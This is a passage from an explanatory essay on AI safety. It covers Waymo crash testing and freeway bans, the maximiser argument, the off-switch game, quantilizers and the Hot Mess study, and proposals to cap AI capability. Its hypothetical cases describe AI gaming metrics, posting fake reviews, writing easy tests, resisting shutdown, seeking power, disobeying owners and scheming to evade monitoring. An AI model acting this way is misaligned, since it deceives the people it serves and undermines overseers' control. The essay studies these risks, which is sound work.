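They fit a and b to real drivers who were watching the road. Suppose a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.6. If a car swerves across the road and the danger becomes clear in half a second, the model responds after 0.8 seconds. If a car edges out of a side road over two seconds, the model responds after 1.7 seconds. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo can make the test harder by lowering a, which is roughly like choosing quicker drivers from the population.

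*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes, and the researchers then replaced one of the drivers with a simulation of the software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had led to the crash, and no crash occurred. In another 39, it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else, and 16 of these required emergency braking or swerving.

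Waymo's software avoided a crash in 12 of the 16 emergencies, and NIEON did so in 10. It reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. The software did better mainly because it responded sooner. NIEON had not started to brake or swerve before the impact in three of its six crashes.

A difference of two crashes is small, and Waymo ran the simulations itself. NIEON also entered each emergency at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. The comparison therefore measures reactions, and can't show whether a careful person would have avoided the emergencies.

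NIEON's response times and braking force come from data on people. Yet Scanlon and colleagues describe it as a driver that "does not exist in the human population", and Kusano et al. (2023) point out that all real drivers sometimes look away from the road. Goldberg's equations similarly improved on clinicians by applying the clinicians' usual way of judging without their lapses. The standard is therefore better than any actual driver but still well short of an ideal reasoner, because NIEON takes over a second to accept that a car is pulling out and an ideal reasoner would not need that long.

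### The crash records

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. Their rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95% lower than that of human drivers.

The human figure comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same cities. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, except freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Both figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo adjusts the human figure upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

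A study from outside the company supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that must be reported to police than human drivers did, although their rate in Austin was higher. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars in Waymo's data drove only on city roads mapped in advance.

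All these comparisons are with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't show how Waymo's cars compare with the careful drivers in the British Act.

### Why other drivers need to know what a car will do

The reduction also varies by type of crash. These are Waymo's injury crashes, next to the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
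|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, which may explain much of the difference. Drivers behind a Waymo may also not expect it to brake when it does, but these totals can't show whether that happens.

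Suppose someone is driving at 60 km/h, 17 metres behind a driverless car, and both cars can brake equally hard. If the driverless car brakes suddenly and the person takes 1.15 seconds to respond, they travel 19 metres before they start to slow down, and they hit it. A driver who has seen a child near the kerb may be ready to brake and respond sooner. But if the driverless car brakes for something only its sensors have detected, the person behind has no warning and may hit the car even when the hazard is real.

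Scanlon and colleagues write that the drivers least likely to start conflicts behave as other road users expect. One of the ten British principles also says that a self-driving vehicle should behave predictably, in a way that others understand. One respondent to the government warned that people might drive more aggressively around a car that seemed too cautious. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* suggests measuring predictability with models of how much a car's behaviour would surprise people. These models could be used to assess driverless cars during development, or form part of the software that drives them.

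This is a good reason to copy how people signal, merge and slow down, but not to copy their mistakes. People can also learn to predict a machine that doesn't behave like a human, as they do with trams. But a driver on a freeway may have only a few seconds to work out what an unfamiliar car is about to do.

### The freeway closures

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that collisions there are more severe, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

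In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had been driving into construction zones. One passenger told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. According to Potter (2026), Waymo's recall report described cars entering closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget (*Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

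The changes did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The DMV says the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the faults. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that the cars could still use ordinary streets and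 that their crash rate per mile was falling.

People drive into closed work zones too, but an attentive person would rarely pass signs and flashing lights to do it. Speeding up towards police lights would surely count as an absurd mistake under Kahneman's test. Driving past the signs into a work zone also fits Schneier and Sanders's point about unfamiliar errors, because road crews put out signs and cones assuming that drivers will understand them.

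### Weighing rare failures against a good average

Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths might still prefer the machines. Suppose that over a year of freeway driving, human drivers would kill ten people. A driverless fleet covering the same distance kills one person in ordinary traffic, but it also enters 12 closed work zones, each time with a probability p of killing a crew of five. The fleet's expected deaths are:

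1 + 12 × 5 × p = 1 + 60p

The fleet is safer overall if p is below 15%, but 12 work zones are too few to establish that. Even if nobody died in any of them, p could plausibly be as high as 22%, since a risk of that size would produce 12 entries without a death about one time in 20.

The sum also counts all deaths equally, whoever bears the risk. Road workers would face a new danger so that other people could travel more safely. Under the British draft, driverless cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group, which is meant to prevent this kind of trade-off.

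A strange failure can also be better evidence of future risk than an ordinary one. A car that doesn't recognise a closure probably shares that fault with every car running the same software, whereas one drunk driver's crash is weak evidence about the next driver. Three of these cars entered the same closure on 5 November. The failures after the recall show that a company can update its whole fleet without fixing the problem.

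Crash statistics can miss such faults, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash rate. A standard based on behaviour catches them better. The British draft would have driverless cars obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services, so the November incidents would count as failures even though nobody was hurt.

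A strict standard can also do harm. Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kalra and Groves, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people would do more good than waiting for much safer ones. California didn't ban the cars altogether, but barred them from the roads where the DMV had found the hazard. If Waymo's cars otherwise crash less than people do on freeways, the ban may cause some crashes by sending passengers back to human drivers. Waymo's published comparison can't be used to calculate how many, because it excludes freeways.

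## Whether a more rational machine is more dangerous

Waymo's cars made mistakes when they misread the road. A machine could also understand its situation perfectly and still do harm because it was pursuing the wrong goal. Better reasoning would then make the harm worse. This possibility is the most serious argument against building anything close to an ideal reasoner.

### The argument step by step

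Suppose a hotel chain puts an AI agent in charge of guest services and tells it to maximise the average star rating in online reviews. The managers really want satisfied guests, but ratings are easier to measure. With invented figures, the agent's options look like this:

| Plan | Expected rating | Guests satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 4.1 | 80% |
| Answer complaints faster | 4.3 | 86% |
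| Give vouchers for five-star reviews | 4.6 | 78% |
| Post fake reviews | 4.9 | 75% |

An agent that thinks of only the first two plans will answer complaints faster, which is what the managers would want, while one that thinks of all four will post fake reviews. The hotel would be better off with the first agent, even though the second is better at maximising.

The general argument runs like this:

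1. The goal is slightly wrong. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so the machine maximises something that only resembles it.
2. The machine pursues that goal consistently. It compares every plan by the same number, and honesty counts only if the number reflects it.
3. The machine exploits flaws in the measure. The more plans it considers, the likelier it is to find one that scores well for a bad reason.
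4. It gains from resources, because money, computing power and access to accounts help with almost any goal.
5. It gains from staying in operation, because a machine that is off can't raise anyone's ratings.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits Steve Omohundro with the 2008 argument that a machine without a survival instinct would still resist shutdown if shutdown would interrupt its task. The paper also quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

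Steps 4 and 5 rest partly on counting. Suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes in a random order, there is a three-in-four chance that the machine must keep running to reach the best one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) generalises this argument and finds the same tendency in many decision rules that fall short of perfect maximisation. But developers don't pick goals at random, and a goal that gave enough weight to obeying a shutdown order would reverse the result.

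Step 3 is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this happens. The top-scoring option may owe part of its score to luck. Raising the score may not improve the outcome that used to rise with it, as with the vouchers. A measure that works in ordinary cases may fail in extreme ones. Someone may also manipulate the measure. These problems tend to appear in roughly that order as optimisation becomes more powerful, so a measure that passes every test with a weak system can still fail with a stronger one.

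The argument works only if the machine cares about some result in the world and that result differs from what people want in a way that matters. Being rational doesn't make a machine's goals good or bad. If the hotel's agent cared about the guests, better reasoning would make it more useful to them.

The argument also assumes that the machine is coherent, meaning that it keeps pursuing the same goal over a long period. Writers who expect this often appeal to money pumps, but those arguments give an agent reason to avoid cycles in its preferences and don't show that it must maximise expected utility. Whether real systems become consistent is therefore an empirical question.

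### Ways to make a machine optimise less

If strong optimisation of a flawed goal is the danger, a designer might weaken the optimisation instead of perfecting the goal. Jessica Taylor's proposal of 2016, the quantilizer, does this by tying the machine to what people would do:

1. Start with the probability that a person in this position would take each possible action.
2. Rank the actions by expected score.
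3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the human probability.
4. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to how often people would choose it.

When q is 1, the machine imitates people. As q approaches zero, it acts more like a maximiser restricted to things people might do.

The attraction is a guarantee about harm. Write P(x) for the probability that a person takes action x, and Q(x) for the probability that the quantilizer does. Step 3 discards some actions and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

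Q(x) ≤ P(x) / q

Let h(x) be the harm that x does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(x) and adding up over all the actions gives:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of a person) / q

Suppose one hotel manager in 1,000 would post fake reviews, which counts as a harm of 1, and no other plan does any harm. The baseline expected harm is then 0.001, and with q at 0.1 the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.1, or 0.01. It reaches that limit here because fake reviews have the highest expected rating, so they are among the top tenth of plans, which it picks from. A maximiser would post them every time, so its expected harm is 1.

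Choosing at random can avoid harmful actions without anyone knowing in advance which ones they are. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples in which one is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but picking the "best" apple by a flawed standard might turn up the rotten one.

The program that played Diplomacy also stayed near human play, but its formula set no limit on how far it could raise a move's probability. In the earlier example, a move that people made 10% of the time rose to over 99.9% once the formula gave enough weight to reward. A quantilizer with q at 0.5 could raise it to 20% at most.

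The guarantee covers one decision at a time. If each carries a 1% risk of disaster, 100 independent decisions carry a 63% risk, compared with about 10% for a person whose risk is 0.1% each time. A designer can apply the method to whole plans instead, but then needs to know how likely people are to follow each long plan. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trustworthy probabilities for human actions would come from. A model that imitates people may be least accurate about rare actions, which matter most here. If the model posts fake reviews one time in 50, the limit rises from 0.01 to 0.2.

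Choosing q is also a problem, because a smaller value raises the score but weakens the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related method and leaves open how a machine might adjust its own threshold as it learns.

Under Simon's satisficing, a seemingly simpler remedy, the managers could tell the agent to accept any plan it expects to reach 4.5 stars. This removes the pressure to find the highest possible rating, but vouchers and fake reviews both pass. The rule doesn't favour the milder plan, so the outcome depends on which one the agent considers first. The quantilizer improves on this because it is unlikely to pick plans that people rarely choose.

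In *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed limiting a machine's computing power and memory to roughly human levels and giving it some human cognitive biases. Limiting computing power makes some sense, since a slower machine would give overseers more time to react. Biases are a much weaker safeguard. They don't stop people from posting fake reviews, and a machine with human overconfidence might be quicker to ignore a warning.

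All these methods make AI less useful. People want AI largely for what they can't do themselves, and nobody wants a diagnostic program that doesn't account for how rare a disease is. A developer who weakens a product also risks losing customers to one who doesn't, and those customers would then use the stronger machine anyway. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation because it restricts a machine's planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless.

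The same document is more favourable to training that rewards a machine for planning only a limited number of steps ahead. It cites Farquhar and colleagues, who tried this on a model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Under ordinary training, the model can learn to write easy tests because its code will then pass. In their version, an overseer judges the tests when the model writes them, and the reward for the tests doesn't depend on whether the code later passes. The model can still plan a good program, but training no longer rewards it for writing easy tests to help its code pass.

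### The off-switch game

Another approach leaves the machine as rational as possible but makes it uncertain about its goal. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed, a robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It has a plan that may be good or bad for the person. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to stop it.

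Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, which is the same whether the plan is good or bad.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
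| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

The last figure comes from 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e. A robot that defers to a perfectly reliable person gains 4 over acting alone, because the person blocks the bad plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, a robot with this goal never has a reason to disable its off switch, and that it gains from keeping the switch if it has any real doubt about the plan, because the person's decision gives it information about whether the plan is good.

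Deferring to a fallible person beats acting only if 6 − 10e is greater than 2, so the person's error rate, e, has to be below 0.4. Deferring to a person who decided by tossing a coin would give the robot an expected value of 1, so the robot would do better to ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

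The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong, and that is no accident. Let p be the probability that the plan is good. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better only when:

e < 1 − p

When a good plan would help as much as a bad one would harm, a rational robot that would otherwise act should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 90% sure of its plan, it should defer to people who err less than 10% of the time, and if it is 99% sure, less than 1%. Human error matters little while the robot is very unsure, but as it learns more, fewer people are reliable enough for it to defer to.

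An overconfident robot will stop deferring to people too soon. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, averaged 97.4% confidence but got only 75.6% right. A robot that overconfident would defer only to people who err less than 2.6% of the time, even though it would gain from asking anyone who errs less than about 24% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that language models overestimate how rational people are. A robot that made this mistake would instead defer more readily, which could make it safer.

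Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the noisy-choice model of human error, in which people rarely make big mistakes. This assumption favours deferring to people in important cases. But many of the errors that Kahneman and Tversky found don't fit the model, because physicians made them when reasoning about serious illnesses.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the person first tells the robot something about their preferences. It also concludes that if people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and it warns against building such systems on models that ignore their own uncertainty. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty will ask about everything and be too slow to be useful.

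The result depends on the robot having the person's good as its goal. The hotel's agent is certain that its goal is ratings, so a manager's order to stop gives it no information relevant to that goal. The game shows what kind of goal would make a rational machine accept correction, but not how to give a machine that goal.

### When a robot should disobey

If a robot can sometimes make a better choice than a fallible person, perhaps it should sometimes refuse orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers its owner's preferences from past orders and acts on those. The obedient robot repeats all its owner's mistakes, but the other can correct for them, so with a perfect model of the owner it always does at least as well as the obedient one.

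A robot's model of what its owner cares about is rarely perfect, and different errors affect its obedience differently. Suppose someone keeps sending a robot out for the most expensive loaf in the shop because they are allergic to something in the cheap bread. A robot that considers only price and taste may conclude that these orders are mistakes and start buying a cheaper loaf. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the owner cares about obeys less than it should. A robot whose model includes irrelevant things obeys more, because it can find a possible reason for almost any order. It still does better than a blindly obedient robot, so they recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

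They also found that a robot with an adequate model should almost always obey the first order, because after only one order, the best guess about the owner's preferences will nearly always be one that makes the order sensible. If the robot calculates that it should refuse, its model is probably missing something, and it can switch to obeying more.

Milli and colleagues conclude that in the long term robots should decide intelligently when to obey. This holds for a robot with a good model, but its owner can't easily tell it from a robot with a bad one, since both refuse orders and can give reasons. For shutdown commands, blind obedience is worth its drawbacks, because stopping a useful robot by mistake usually wastes some time, whereas failing to stop a harmful one may allow irreversible damage.

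### The Hot Mess study

Everything so far assumes a machine that pursues its goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by acting inconsistently, which the paper calls being a "hot mess".

They divided error into squared bias and variance, as in the bakery example, but here both terms describe one model answering the same question many times. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

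The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this division that works with probabilities, and for the software tasks, they checked which tests the code passed.

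Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the rise might only reflect the difficulty of the questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split each model's answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate on average, but a considerably larger share of their error was inconsistent.

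Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So the warning sign is a model that happens to think longer than it usually does about a question, perhaps because it is not making progress, rather than a large reasoning budget.

Among the Qwen3 models, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent or about the same on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

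Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad goal. Their reasons are that language models have to learn to act as optimisers, which is a very particular way to behave, and that random errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because steady errors accumulate too. Suppose each step of a task adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a constant error of 0.1. After ten steps the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1. After 100 steps both are 100, and after 1,000 steps the variance is 1,000 and the squared bias is 10,000. In this simple case, the small constant error matters more than inconsistency once a task runs past 100 steps.

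### What critics said about it

The most common complaint was about the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The paper's definition makes this model extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, even though its total error is tiny. By the same definition, a rock is perfectly coherent. A model with a low error rate may still be able to pursue a goal, even if most of its error is variance.

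The post also objects that the study more or less assumes there are no schemers, meaning models that hide their real goals and behave well while people are watching. A schemer could give erratic answers to hard science questions and still be consistent about its hidden goals.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's main experiments don't establish its conclusion. Comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question rules out one rival explanation, that harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more inconsistency. But it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the inconsistency, because a model that starts badly may reason for longer as a result.

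A commenter on RobertM's post, apparently a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The paper's terminology also changed, from "incoherence" in the conference abstract to "error-incoherence" in a later version.

The paper's most important qualification is that its tasks had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, a training objective that was not seriously wrong. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink. The hotel's agent is such a case, because making it more reliable would only make it post fake reviews more reliably. The study is therefore decent evidence against assuming that models are already consistent maximisers, but very little evidence about what would happen if they became consistent maximisers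 with a flawed goal.

### The hazards of inconsistency

An inconsistent machine is unsafe. Suppose an agent that manages company databases deletes a database by mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 100 trials has a 99% chance of missing the problem. If companies then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will delete about 100 databases daily, and nobody could have predicted these deletions from its goals.

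Averaging helps with this kind of error. When Hägele and colleagues combined several of o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so combining eight would cut it to an eighth. The bias didn't change, because every answer shared it. But an agent can't average actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database. It can propose an action several times and go ahead only if the proposals agree, though this takes more computation at every step, and someone has to decide which actions justify it.

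Inconsistency also makes a safety test harder to interpret. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time, so a developer who asked once would have learned little about its next response. A model that usually has no steady goal could still pursue a harmful one throughout a single task, which might be long enough to cause harm.

### A limit on how far AI exceeds people

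In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's reason goes further than the maximiser argument because it applies even to a perfectly aligned system, which OpenAI says could slip beyond human control. People have no way to check a machine that reasons far beyond their understanding, whatever its goals are.

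Unlike artificial stupidity, the proposal would let machines become much better than people at many things and would bind competing developers together, which answers the objection that anyone who holds back alone will lose. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security. This put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it didn't know whether its rivals were following comparable standards. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

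One of those details is how to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure a few days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Before a language model learns to do anything else, developers pretrain it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen, usually as a logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(average of log of the probability given to the token that came next)

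Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would score 0.92, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would score 0.69.

On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity score of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He uses perplexity mainly because tests of particular skills can't cover a skill nobody has thought to test, while perplexity has kept falling as new abilities appeared. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't name a first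 limit or a date.

Pachocki admits that laboratories use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that perplexity misses whatever models gain after pretraining. The second problem is the larger one. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December that perplexity, which he calls pretraining loss, doesn't depend on this stage at all. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

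| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* about OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He still thinks the measure is useful, and pretraining has improved quickly since then.

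Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss, as Goodhart's law would predict. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes two further worries from Anthropic's reply: developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, and they would use the wait to find better ways to train.

The first of these matters most for the maximiser argument. Pretraining mainly teaches a model to predict, while reinforcement learning rewards it for getting a high score. A limit on pretraining alone would give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which could turn a predictor into a maximiser. Kaplan warns that flawed reward environments can lead agents to pursue the score itself.

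Kaplan's figures also suggest that a more capable model does not necessarily behave worse. On Anthropic's automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, so part of the improvement may be limited to tests.

He favours several checks over a single limit. Developers would measure models once all their training is complete, test directly whether they can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new model internally to help build its successor, to give people time to find its faults before they are passed on to the next model.
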